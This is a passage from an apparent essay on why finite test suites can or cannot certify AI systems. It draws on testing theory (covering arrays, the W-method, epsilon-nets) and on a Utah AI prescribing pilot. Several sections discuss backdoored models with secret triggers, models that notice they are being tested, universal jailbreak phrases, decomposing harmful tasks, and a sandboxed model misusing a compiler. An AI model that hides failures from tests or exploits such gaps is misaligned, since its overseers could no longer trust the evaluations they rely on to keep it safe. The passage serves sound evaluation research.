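Another tester may assume that any failures fill an unbroken stretch of at least 50 lengths, which could be anywhere. Under that assumption, 20 passed probes, at 50, 100, 150 and so on up to 1,000 pages, certify the model, since any 50 consecutive whole numbers include a multiple of 50. Nineteen probes can't be enough, because the lengths divide into 20 separate stretches (1 to 50 pages, 51 to 100 and so on), and the model might fail only in a stretch that has no probe.

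If a third tester thinks the model could fail at just one length, such as 437 pages, they need all 1,000 probes.

The table also lists how many systems each tester considers possible, including the safe one, and the minimum number of probes needed to tell them apart under the log₂ M bound.

| Assumption about failures | Possible systems (M) | log₂ M, rounded up | Probes to certify |
|---|---|---|---|
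| Every length above some threshold | 1,001 | 10 | 1 |
| One stretch of at least 50 lengths | 452,677 | 19 | 20 |
| One isolated length | 1,001 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Any combination of lengths | 2^1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The number of probes needed depends on how much the failure sets overlap. With a threshold, they all contain the 1,000-page input, so one probe is enough to certify the system. No two isolated failures share an input, so certifying the system takes 1,000 probes. The variety of the inputs can't explain this difference, because it is the same in every row. The number of possible systems doesn't explain it either, since the threshold and the isolated failure both allow 1,001. The stretches allow about 450 times as many systems as the isolated failure but need a fiftieth of the probes.

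Identifying the threshold takes more probes than certifying it. By starting in the middle and halving the range each time, the tester can find the threshold within 10 probes, as many as the bound requires. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) compares ways of learning a similar threshold. The error shrinks roughly as 1/n with n random examples, and roughly as 1/2^n with n examples chosen by halving. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs only two examples, one on either side of it.

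Halving doesn't work for the isolated failure, even though the bound is again 10. A pass/fail result carries a full bit of information only if both outcomes are equally likely. If all 1,001 systems are equally likely, the first probe has a 1 in 1,001 chance of finding the failure, so its result carries about 0.011 bits.

A small number of probes is reliable only if the assumption that justifies it is true. If the first tester is wrong and the model fails only at 437 pages, the model passes the single probe at 1,000 pages and the certificate is worthless. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that testing can work even when a system's possible behaviour is infinite, as long as that behaviour can be divided into classes, or bounded in some other way, well enough for "coverage" to mean something. The paper argues that AI agents weaken the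 assumptions this requires, including a stable set of actions and of relevant input classes.

### The enumeration paradox

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that no such assumption can make testing, or even training, enough to guarantee safety. People use machine learning, Yao says, because they can't write down all the rules for behaving well. A model learns rules from examples, and making it safe requires a comprehensive set of examples. But compiling that set would require knowing all the rules, which nobody does. Yao calls this the "enumeration paradox" and concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

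The part most relevant to testing is a theorem that every finite audit is incomplete. Given any finite set of tests, Yao constructs a system that behaves safely on every tested input and catastrophically on one untested input. The proof of this untested-input argument is sound. It shows that for any test suite, some conceivable system would pass and still be unsafe, but it does not show whether the particular system being tested might be one.

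Yao bridges the gap by assuming that the AI architecture is expressive enough to produce any pattern of outputs on any set of m inputs. Yao calls this assumption minimal because neural networks can memorise finite sets of training examples. It is plausible that some setting of a network's weights could produce any such pattern, but the tester faces one setting, which a particular training process produced. To conclude that all N probes are necessary, one has to assume that training might have produced an isolated failure on any input, and the ability to memorise doesn't establish that.

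Yao also assumes that safety means safety on every possible input. Yao argues that capable systems are powerful optimisers that may seek out edge cases, that they may behave well during testing and differently afterwards, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. These are serious reasons to want a guarantee that covers the worst input, but such a guarantee doesn't by itself require many probes. In the threshold example, one probe guarantees safety on all 1,000 inputs. Yao's conclusion depends on the expressiveness assumption, which allows for a system that fails on any one input and is safe on all the others.

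Another of Yao's calculations shows how strong that assumption is. With four yes/no features there are 16 inputs and 2^16 = 65,536 possible patterns of safe and unsafe behaviour, of which Yao counts one as perfectly safe. The calculation is meant to show that safe systems are extremely rare, but it gives every pattern equal weight. If training picked patterns that way, a system that had behaved safely on 15 of the 16 inputs would still have a 50% chance of failing on the last one. Results on some inputs would never help predict behaviour on others, so machine learning, which Yao describes as generalising from examples, couldn't work.

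A failure set can be unpredictable and still easy to hit. Yao describes a system with a hidden cryptographic trigger and argues that verifying its safety is as hard as breaking the cryptography. But Yao's trigger fires on about half of all inputs, so the chance that twenty random probes would all miss it is less than one in a million. Random probes would be unlikely to find a trigger that fired only on a single secret phrase.

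Yao's pessimism seems most justified when someone could have tampered with a model's training. A careful tester's list then has to include systems that fail only when given one secret phrase, so the hitting condition requires a probe for every phrase the attacker might have chosen. The same holds if the model itself might be looking for a signal that a test is over.

The paradox about rules also has some force. The 22 examples identify a ten-dimensional box only because the teacher and learner already know it is a box, and nobody has a comparable description of "avoid harm". Still, a judge can often recognise a harmful answer without a complete list of rules, so testing doesn't need the full list that Yao's argument requires. One of Yao's proposals is to limit the expressive power of AI systems until verification becomes feasible. This would shorten the list of systems that a test suite has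 to rule out to meet the hitting condition.

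## When a finite test suite is enough

A modest number of probes can hit every failure set a system might have if there are few enough inputs to try them all, if the inputs fall into groups within which the system behaves the same way, if the system has a small memory, or if any failures fill a large region with a simple shape. A language model behind an open text box probably meets none of these conditions. Developers can get closer to them by restricting what the model receives and what it can do.

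### Trying every input

Suppose a clinic puts a language model behind a form with five questions, each with four possible answers. There are 4^5 = 1,024 ways to fill in the form. A tester who tries all of them has tested every possible input.

If each completed form and its instructions total 1,000 tokens and each answer is 200 tokens, a probe costs 1.6 cents at Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, and the whole suite costs about $16. Ten more questions of the same type would raise the number of forms to 4^15, just over a billion, and running them all would cost about $17 million, not including the cost of judging the answers.

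Passing every probe once may still not be enough. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, note that exhaustive testing proves a program correct only if the program is deterministic and its results don't depend on hidden internal state. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same probe can produce different answers. A tester can remove most of this randomness by having the software always pick the most likely token. Repeating each probe many times is another option, but it still leaves some chance of missing a rare failure.

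Hidden state is harder to handle. The same form might get a different answer because the developer's instructions include today's date, or because the model has notes from an earlier conversation. Anything like this that can vary is another input, so the true number of inputs is larger than 1,024.

The certificate also applies only to the version tested. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists instability under change among six risks of using language models in fields such as healthcare. Providers release new versions, and developers edit the instructions or the documents that the model uses. This is a minor problem for the five-question form, because rerunning the suite costs only another $16.

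### Inputs that behave alike

When there are too many inputs to try each one, software testers usually sort them into groups and try one or two from each. This relies on the uniformity assumption, that if one input in a group passes, they all do. John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart wrote about how to choose such tests in 1975, and Gilles Bernot, Marie-Claude Gaudel and Bruno Marre made the assumption an explicit part of a theory of testing in 1991.

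Gaudel and Le Gall use the example of a program that stores a collection of whole numbers, possibly with repeats. Six rules describe what it should do. One implies that removing 0 from a collection with two 0s leaves a collection with one. Each rule covers infinitely many cases because there are infinitely many numbers. A tester who assumes that the program treats all the cases under a rule alike needs only six tests. This assumption may be safe if the code only compares numbers with each other, which a programmer can check by reading the code. A related assumption, regularity, is that a program which works for every collection up to some size also works for larger ones.

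Ashby worked out when this kind of grouping is legitimate for the states of a machine. One of the machines in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* has five states and moves between them as follows:

| State now | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Next state** | e | b | a | b | e |

Suppose an observer can't tell a from d, or b from e, and so sees only three states: K (a or d), L (c) and M (b or e). K always leads to M, L always leads to K, and M always stays at M. This simplified machine is as predictable as the original. Another observer sees only two states, P (a, b or c) and Q (d or e). For this observer, P sometimes leads to Q and sometimes stays at P, depending on whether the machine is in a, b or c, so the behaviour looks random.

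Merging states therefore works only if all the states in a group lead to states in the same group. Most groupings don't meet this condition, even for small machines. In one of Ashby's exercises, only six of the 15 possible groupings of a four-state machine work, including leaving every state separate and merging all four.

A grouping that works can save a lot of effort. Four facts about even and odd numbers (even times even is even, even times odd is even, and so on) determine whether any product of whole numbers is even or odd. Ashby contrasts these with another four facts, 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 4 = 8, 4 × 2 = 8 and 4 × 4 = 16, which don't determine 4 × 8. He calls the first kind of knowledge "partial and yet complete in itself". But a tester can't create such knowledge just by choosing convenient groups. A calculator with a fault that affects only the number 14,792 might get 2 × 2, 2 × 3, 3 ×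 2 and 3 × 3 right and still return an odd number for 14,792 × 2.

Testers of language models tend to group prompts by meaning, such as "requests for a drug dose, in French". This grouping is valid only if the model's responses to all the prompts in a group get the same verdict. In a conversation, Ashby's condition also requires the prompts to leave the model in equivalent positions for the next message. Two greetings may both get a harmless reply, but they don't belong in the same group if one contains an instruction that the model follows three turns later.

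Language models fail to meet this condition often enough that testers can't rely on it. Zhou describes research on universal trigger phrases, which make a model break its policies. Adding such a phrase to a request that the model refuses doesn't change the request's subject, so grouping tests by subject puts both versions together even though one passes and the other fails. Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, as Trajectory Labs did, has a similar effect.

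A tester can easily check a grouping by trying several prompts from each group and looking for disagreements. A single disagreement refutes the uniformity assumption for that group, but agreement doesn't prove it, however many prompts are tried. After a disagreement, the tester would naturally split the group, as Ashby expected a dissatisfied observer to do by learning to distinguish more states. For a language model, nobody knows how many splits would be enough. Ashby remarks that a bridge builder can ignore atoms and treat girders as units because the nature of girders happens to permit it, but nobody has found units of that kind for prompts.

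### Systems with a small memory

If a system remembers earlier inputs, the tester has to try sequences of inputs, and there are infinitely many sequences. A finite suite can still be complete if the system's memory is small enough.

The classic way to build such a suite is the W-method, which M. P. Vasilevskii published in 1973 and Tsun Chow independently in 1978. The tester starts with a specification written as a finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as inputs arrive. The system under test is a black box, meaning the tester can see its inputs and outputs but not its workings. The tester aims to establish that the system behaves exactly as specified.

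Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, illustrate the method with a four-state machine. It is equivalent to a box with two buttons, a and b, and a lamp that should be on exactly when the second-to-last press was a. Such a box needs four states because it has to remember, for each of the last two presses, whether it was a. The tester does three things:

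1. Reach every state. Pressing nothing, a, aa and ab leads to the four different states.
2. From each of these states, press each button.
3. Find out which state the box is now in, by looking at the lamp, pressing a, and looking again. The first look shows whether the second-to-last press was a, and the next look shows the same for the last press.

If the tester watches the lamp throughout and resets the box before each sequence, five sequences totalling 18 presses are enough: aaaa, aaba, abaa, abba and ba. A box that passes and has no more than four states will light its lamp correctly for every sequence, however long.

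The price rises steeply if the box might have more states than the specification. Let n be the number of states in the specification, k the number of possible inputs, and m the largest number of states that the box could have. Between reaching a state and identifying the next one, the tester now has to insert every sequence of up to m − n + 1 inputs. According to Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, the number of test sequences is of the order of

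n² × k^(m−n+1).

The formula includes n² because there are n states to reach and up to about n sequences for telling them apart. The other factor counts the arbitrary inputs in between. The formula gives only an order of magnitude. For the lamp it gives 32, although five sequences are enough.

A gate that lets an AI agent make a payment only after a person has approved it might have a specification with five states and three possible commands. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) note in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that each extra yes/no variable in the code can double the number of states. For example, a programmer might have left in a debugging switch that isn't in the specification.

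| Hidden yes/no variables | Most states the gate could have (m) | Order of the number of test sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 | 18,225 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.1 billion |
| 3 | 40 | 3.8 × 10^18 |

A cleverer method can't avoid this growth in general. The gate might work like a combination lock, paying out without approval after one particular sequence of commands. A tester who doesn't know the combination has to try every combination. Larrauri and Bloem note that later methods often do better in practice but that the W-method is optimal in the worst case.

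Without any limit on the number of states, no finite suite is complete. Vaandrager and Melse prove this by noting that if the longest test has N inputs, a box could behave correctly for the first N and go wrong after that. *Intrinsic Properties of Complete Test Suites* (2015) calculates a number of states with which a faulty box can pass a particular suite. The number is the length of the shortest test that isn't the beginning of a longer one, plus one, multiplied by the number of states in the specification. In one example, the specification has two states, and the tests 0000 and 100 are enough for any box with two states. The rule gives (3 + 1) × 2 = 8, so some faulty box with eight states passes both tests, although the one constructed in the proof needs only four.

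Vaandrager and Melse found that the W-method covers far more systems than its inventors designed it for. Instead of limiting the number of states, they require every state of the box to be within a few inputs of a place that the tester reaches by following the specification. In the payment example, the suite for m = 10 is also complete for any gate whose states all lie within five commands of those places. Such a gate could have as many as 1,336 states. This assumption allows a large memory but rules out a long combination, so it may be reasonable for accidental bugs but is much less so for a deliberate back door.

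For a language model, both assumptions are hard to defend. A model that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of states, but any two different conversations may leave it in different states, and there are 10^500 possible conversations of just 100 tokens. Also, no finite state machine specifies "avoid harm". Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to non-deterministic machines, in which the same input can lead to any of several states. This relaxes the requirement of determinism, but a finite suite still needs some limit on what the box could be. Test awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, would be a hidden variable of the kind that makes the table grow.

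The method is more useful for the ordinary software around a model. A developer may be able to certify that the gate never executes a payment without approval, even if they can't certify that the agent will never request a bad payment.

### Failures that are large and simple in shape

In the password example, 20 evenly spaced probes were enough if any failures filled an unbroken stretch of at least 50 of the 1,000 lengths. With a million lengths and stretches of at least 50,000, 20 probes would still be enough. The number of probes needed depends on the share of inputs that fail, not on how many inputs there are.

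In 1987 the computer scientists David Haussler and Emo Welzl proved a much more general result of this type, the epsilon-net theorem. The tester chooses a fraction ε and agrees to ignore any failure set that makes up less than that share of the inputs. The tester also needs to know how complicated the possible failure sets are. The theorem measures this by their Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the sets can split in every possible way. For unbroken stretches, d = 2. Given two page counts, a stretch can contain both, neither, or either one alone. Given three, no stretch can contain the outer two without the middle one.

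Suppose the tester picks probes at random, and the number of probes is at least the larger of

(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(8d/ε).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the suite includes an input from every possible failure set that makes up a share of ε or more. The number of inputs, N, doesn't appear in either formula. For stretches that fill at least 5% of the inputs, and δ = 1%, the theorem requires about 2,700 probes whether there are a million inputs or 10^500. This is far more than the 20 a careful tester would need, because the formula covers randomly chosen probes and any collection of failure sets with the same VC dimension. For failures that form a box in a ten-dimensional grid, d = 20, and catching every box that fills at least 1% of the grid takes about 223,000 random probes.

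A suite of this type catches all the large failure sets at once, so it stays valid even if a developer builds the system after seeing the suite, as long as the failures still have the assumed shape. A random sample can be much smaller if it is used to test only one system that is already finished.

The theorem requires the failure set to be both large and simple. If it had to fill at least 1% of the inputs but could otherwise be any set, a suite that left 1% of the inputs untried could miss it completely, so the tester would have to try more than 99% of them. If the failures formed a single stretch but might fill only a trillionth of the inputs, the tester would need about a trillion probes, even if they were perfectly placed.

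We don't yet know how simple a language model's failures are. For neural networks in general, the VC dimension grows at least roughly in proportion to the number of adjustable weights. If we take a VC dimension of d = 100 billion for illustration, and ε = 1%, the theorem requires about 3.7 × 10^15 probes. A machine that ran a trillion probes a second would finish in about an hour. This is far fewer probes than trying every input would take, but far too many for current evaluations. The true figure might be lower, because training produces only some of the patterns that a network could represent.

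A more serious problem is that many of the failures that worry developers happen only with prompts designed to cause them, and such prompts make up a negligible share of any ordinary distribution. A test suite that caught every type of failure occurring on more than 1% of prompts could still miss all of these failures.

### Restricting the system instead of enlarging the suite

A developer can design the product so that one of these conditions holds. The simplest case is the five-question form, which reduces the number of possible prompts from 10^500 to 1,024.

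If a few lines of ordinary code discard everything the model produces except ten approved replies, a programmer can read the code and confirm that no prompt will produce any other reply. This rules out whole categories of failure without any tests. The model can still give the wrong one of the ten replies, and the filter doesn't reduce the number of inputs on which it might do so.

Restricting an agent's tools has a similar effect, but the effect is easy to overestimate. Removing an agent's email tool stops it from sending email only if none of its other tools can send it. As the sandboxed model's misuse of a compiler showed, tools can make actions possible that aren't obvious from a list of the tools.

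Larrauri and Bloem study how to test a component that receives its inputs only from another component whose workings are known. The tester then has to try only the input sequences that the known component can produce. In their experiments, this made it possible to test combinations with up to a thousand states, and it clearly outperformed methods that treated the whole combination as a black box. A fixed form in front of a language model helps for the same reason. Putting a language model in front of another program doesn't reduce the testing that program needs, because the model might send it almost any text.

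Many products need to accept free text, so developers put a filter in front of the model. But the filter also needs testing, and Zhou treats these guardrails as a separate layer with its own test objectives. In one of Zhou's examples, an assistant in a clinical research platform should answer questions about configuring the software, but a user asks it for a diagnosis. A filter that decides whether a question is in scope could receive any of the same 10^500 possible prompts as the assistant. If the filter is another language model, testers face the same problem of covering its possible inputs, though they have only two outputs to judge.

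If a filter accepts only exact matches from a list of 1,000 approved questions, the assistant behind it has only 1,000 possible inputs, and a programmer can verify the filter by reading its code. A filter that blocks a million known attacks still lets through almost all of the 10^500 possible prompts.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot accepts only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, told KSL that its clinicians handle prescriptions for any medicine that isn't applied to the skin (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). The AI's possible outputs are therefore restricted to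 a short list of skin treatments and a referral.

A few creams may well be enough for thousands of patients, just as sherry and gin were enough for the butler's three guests. In Ashby's terms, the system may have all the variety it needs. But this doesn't determine how many tests are needed to check whether the AI gives each patient the right cream.

The inputs are far more varied than the outputs. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a questionnaire followed by a scan of the face from five angles. Even a single grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^24,082 possible forms, far more than the 10^500 prompts. Nobody can test them all, so the testers have to rely on some version of the uniformity assumption, such as assuming that faces with similar acne get similar treatment whatever the lighting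 or skin tone. Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. How much those cases show depends on whether they included every group of patients that the AI treats differently.

The pilot relies on physician review as well as testing. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of review, and ABC News gives the details. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the next stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

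In the first stage, the physicians are part of the regulator, in Ashby's sense, because they can stop a bad prescription. Later, a bad prescription reaches the patient before a physician reviews it, and once the 10% sampling begins, a physician may never review it. To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, no serious adverse events, and 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians. The agreement target would allow five disagreements in 100 cases, so it limits the AI's error rate without ruling out errors.

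The legal terms restrict the system too. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months and forbids the company to use its exemption for any service outside its proposal. Any change to the proposal needs written consent from all parties. The pilot is open only to adults, but Fadul told KSL that he would like to offer the service to patients as young as 13. Clean results from adults would support that extension only if teenagers belong in the same group, which the company would have to test separately.

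## Covering combinations of factors, and why this fails for language models

Software testers often face products with too many configurations to try, such as an online shop that has to work with every mix of browser, database and payment card. They usually cover every small combination of settings instead of every complete configuration. This takes relatively few tests and catches most faults in ordinary software. Several research groups have tried to apply the method to language models, where the reasons for trusting it largely don't apply.

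### Nine tests instead of 81

Tzanakis (2017), in *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*, describes a shop with four factors, or things that can vary, and three possible values for each. That makes 3^4 = 81 configurations. If the only faults are clashes between two values, such as one browser and one database, nine tests are enough to find them all:

| Test | Card | Web server | Browser | Database |
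|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Visa | IIS | Mozilla | MySQL |
| **2** | Visa | Apache | Chrome | PostgreSQL |
| **3** | Visa | Sun | Opera | Oracle |
| **4** | Mastercard | IIS | Chrome | Oracle |
| **5** | Mastercard | Apache | Opera | MySQL |
| **6** | Mastercard | Sun | Mozilla | PostgreSQL |
| **7** | American Express | IIS | Opera | PostgreSQL |
| **8** | American Express | Apache | Mozilla | Oracle |
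| **9** | American Express | Sun | Chrome | MySQL |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their values. For example, Visa is tested with each of the three databases, and Chrome with each of the three web servers. The six pairs of columns have nine combinations each, which makes 54 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers six pairs, so at least nine tests are needed.

Mathematicians call such a list a covering array. It has strength t if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears somewhere in the list. The array above has strength 2, which testers call pairwise.

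Visa, Apache and Opera never occur together in this array, so a fault that needed all three would go unnoticed. The nine tests contain 36 of the 108 possible triples and would miss a fault that depended on any of the other 72.

A short list of tests can catch every fault that needs two particular values, because each of these faults appears in all nine configurations that have both values. A fault that needs four particular values appears in only one of the 81 configurations, so the tester has to run all of them to be sure of catching it.

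### How the number of tests grows

There are v^t ways to combine the values of t factors with v values each, and a single test contains only one of them. An array of strength t therefore needs at least v^t tests.

The number of factors matters much less. To cover 16 factors with three values each, a tester can arrange them in a four-by-four square. In the first nine tests, the factors in each row share a value, as if each row were a single factor in the table above. In the next nine, the factors in each column share a value. Any two factors are in different rows or different columns, so at least one set of nine tests contains every combination of their values. Eighteen tests cover 16 factors, and applying the same method again covers 256 factors with 36 tests. Squaring the number of factors only doubles the number of tests, which therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of factors.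 Tzanakis notes that a simple algorithm achieves logarithmic growth for any fixed t and v.

Twenty factors with five values each have 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, complete configurations, but 50 tests are enough to cover all the pairs. The construction starts with six factors, whose values are numbered 0 to 4. Two of them, a and b, run through all 25 combinations, and the other four take the values a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, subtracting multiples of five where necessary. (The table above uses the same method with three values.) These 25 tests cover all the pairs among six factors, so the square arrangement covers those among 36 factors with 50 tests, more than the 20 needed.

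Higher strengths cost far more. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, give an upper limit based on picking every value at random. With k factors, there are C(k,t) × v^t combinations to cover, where C(k,t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k. A random test contains any particular one of these combinations with probability 1/v^t. After

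N = log(C(k,t) × v^t) / log(v^t / (v^t − 1))

random tests, the average number of missing combinations is one. Rounding N up to the next whole number brings the average below one, so at least one list of that length must miss none. For 20 factors of five values, this gives the following figures, except that the 50 in the first row comes from the square arrangement:

| Strength (t) | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Tests that are enough |
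|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 125 | 1,478 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 625 | 9,320 |
| 6 | 605,625,000 | 15,625 | about 316,000 |

### Why small combinations are enough for ordinary software

The usual evidence for testing at low strengths comes from Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo, who found in 2004 that every known fault in the software systems they studied could be triggered by a combination of at most six factors. Sarkar and Colbourn summarise this line of research as showing that tests of all pairs would detect 70% of faults, tests of all triples 90%, and tests of all six-way combinations every fault in the systems examined. According to Tzanakis, a review of 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States found that strengths of 2, 3 and 4 would have caught 97%, 99% and 100% of the defects.

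Kuhn later collected similar curves for browsers, web servers, databases and network software. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023) reports that nobody has seen a failure involving more than six variables. In *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers predicts how well it detects faults.

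Six is the maximum observed among faults that someone noticed and diagnosed, not a proven limit. A fault that needed ten factors to coincide might occur so rarely that nobody ever reported it.

Kuhn's slides also suggest why most faults involve only a few factors. Programs contain branches, such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300", and most branches mention only a few variables. A model based on the number of conditions in each branch comes close to the observed curves. As people use and repair a program, the simple faults disappear first, leaving those that involve more factors. This may be why faults in web servers were more complex than those in medical devices.

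Neither part of this explanation is reassuring for language models. A neural network runs the same code on every input, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights instead of readable branches, so there is no obvious reason for its failures to involve few factors. Popular models also have hundreds of millions of users, including many who try to break them, so the simplest failures are probably removed first. Kuhn lists as an open research question whether the six-factor pattern holds for autonomous systems.

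### What a clean result would prove

If a system passes every test in a covering array of strength t, the tester can rule out all failures under four conditions:

- The tester's list includes every factor that matters, with every value that matters.
- No failure needs more than t of these factors to have particular values.
- Whenever those values occur together, the failure occurs, whatever the other factors are.
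- The judge recognises the failure.

These conditions are fairly plausible for the online shop. Its engineers know which databases it supports, a clash between a browser and a database usually happens every time, and a failed payment is easy to see. Language models cause problems for all four conditions.

### Text has no list of factors

The most literal approach treats each position in a prompt as a factor and each token as a value. Prompts of 100 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, then have 100 factors with 100,000 values each. A pairwise array needs at least 100,000^2 = 10^10 probes, which is far fewer than the 10^500 possible prompts. At Anthropic's prices for Claude Fable 5.2, with answers of 100 tokens, running 10^10 probes would still cost about $48 million. Covering triples would take at least 10^15 probes and cost about $4.8 trillion.

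The money would also be badly spent, because nearly all of these probes would be gibberish, with two tokens from a dangerous request among 98 unrelated ones. A model's answer to such a prompt is very weak evidence of how it would answer the request itself.

Researchers therefore choose factors by hand. In 2023, Garn, Kampel and Leithner applied pairwise testing to the wording of single questions, in what they presented as pioneering work. They took a question from BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, and treated its words as factors and synonyms as the values. If the synonyms preserve the meaning, the right answer stays the same, so responses can be checked against the benchmark's answer. Garn and his colleagues ran the resulting questions on two early language models, T5 and LLaMA, and concluded that the method was workable.

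A question with ten replaceable words and three choices for each has 59,049 versions, and the square arrangement covers every pair of word choices with 18 of them. But these are all versions of one question, so testing them provides no evidence about the next question in the benchmark, let alone about questions outside it.

Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, chose broader factors for testing whether models refuse harmful requests. Their tool, also called ASTRAL, uses 14 safety categories (such as drug abuse or privacy violation), six writing styles (such as slang or role-play) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert). A language model wrote three prompts for each of the 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 combinations, giving 1,260 prompts. This experiment used the full grid, though the tool can also generate pairwise subsets, and 84 combinations would have covered every pair.

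ASTRAL found nearly twice as many unsafe responses as the same number of prompts from an existing dataset. A single factor can also have a large effect. In one version of the experiment, GPT-3.5 gave unsafe responses to 153 of 210 role-play prompts but only 10 of 210 slang prompts. Llama 2 gave none to the role-play prompts, so someone who had tested only Llama 2 might have dropped role-play from later tests as harmless.

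The grid covers all combinations of its three factors, but it leaves out others that might matter, such as language, the length of the conversation and the developer's instructions. Ugarte and colleagues mention language as a possible extra dimension. The values chosen for each factor can also become outdated. The researchers found that an existing safety dataset with 839 drug-related entries mentioned fentanyl only once, although it is now the leading cause of drug deaths worldwide. To keep their prompts current, they gave the prompt-writing model access to recent news.

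Even with a perfect list of factors, testing every combination could miss some of a language model's behaviour. In the online shop, "Chrome with MySQL" specifies what to install, apart from version numbers. Each cell of ASTRAL's grid, however, contains an enormous number of prompts, and three of them represent the rest only if the uniformity assumption holds, which it often doesn't for language models.

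### Failures can depend on order, length and many words at once

A request usually needs several words to be harmful. If each token is a factor, a ten-token phrase at a fixed place in the prompt is a ten-way combination, so an array guaranteed to contain every such phrase needs at least 100,000^10 = 10^50 probes. If the phrase starts one token later, it counts as a different combination.

A tester could make "contains this phrase" a factor with two values, yes and no, but only if they already knew the phrase. The ten-way combination would then become a single value, and two probes would cover the factor. So the strength of an interaction depends on how the tester describes the input, much as variety in Ashby's sense depends on the observer.

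Prompt length is also a problem, because a covering array has a fixed number of factors and prompts can be any length. A tester can add "short", "medium" and "long" as values, but a model that reveals a password only when the prompt is exactly 437 pages long would probably pass the tests.

For testing order, a better tool is the sequence covering array, which contains every possible order of any t items. In 2025, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used one in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* to test whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model, changed its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options were reordered. Four options can appear in 24 orders, but six of these are enough to put any three options in every possible order, so they tried those six for each question, along with the original.

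At least one reordering changed the model's answer to 21% of the marketing questions, 50% of the philosophy questions and 98% of the algebra questions. The algebra figure may mostly reflect guessing, since the model got only 21 of the 100 original questions right, fewer than the 25 expected from random choice.

In four subjects, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried all 23 alternative orders. The six orders in the array caught between 78% and 100% of the unstable questions that the full set exposed (63 out of 70 in business ethics, for example). This is a good result for about a quarter of the effort, but in one subject the array missed more than a fifth of the unstable questions.

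Some of these misses may come from orders that depend on all four options, which an array of strength 3 doesn't cover completely. Others may be due to chance, because the model didn't always give the same answer to the same order, and a random change is more likely to appear in 23 attempts than in six. We can't tell how much each explanation contributes without repeating each order many times.

### A combination may fail only some of the time

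Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate when a system's outputs are random. In the online shop, a clash between Chrome and MySQL that stops every payment will appear in the one test that contains both. Suppose instead that a certain pair of values makes a language model fail 1% of the time. A single probe has a 99% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs n attempts, where

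0.99^n ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 299. Running the 50-probe suite 299 times takes 14,950 responses. That is affordable, but it still leaves a 5% chance of missing a failure that the original suite was supposed to rule out.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest building repetition into the array, so that each combination appears several times. This has an advantage over rerunning identical probes because the other factors take different values each time. If one of those values hides a failure, another test of the same combination may still reveal it.

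When a model refuses requests on one topic, its refusals can hide failures that would appear on another. In the version of the ASTRAL experiment described above, Llama 2 gave no unsafe response to any of the 90 prompts about animal abuse. A pairwise suite that tried a risky combination of style and persuasion technique only in a prompt about animal abuse would have found nothing, even if the same combination led to unsafe responses to requests about fraud. Strictly speaking, that failure depends on three values: the style, the persuasion technique and the topic.

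Some failures are much more stable. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used a program to turn 97 harmful requests into 1,836 reworded versions, which they gave to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When a model refused an original request but appeared to comply with a reworded one, they ran the reworded prompt four more times. The model appeared to comply again in about 80% of these repeats.

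This figure doesn't show that failures in general are stable. A prompt that fails 1% of the time had only a 1% chance of getting onto the rerun list, so the list consists mainly of prompts that fail often.

### Judges miss failures and report false ones

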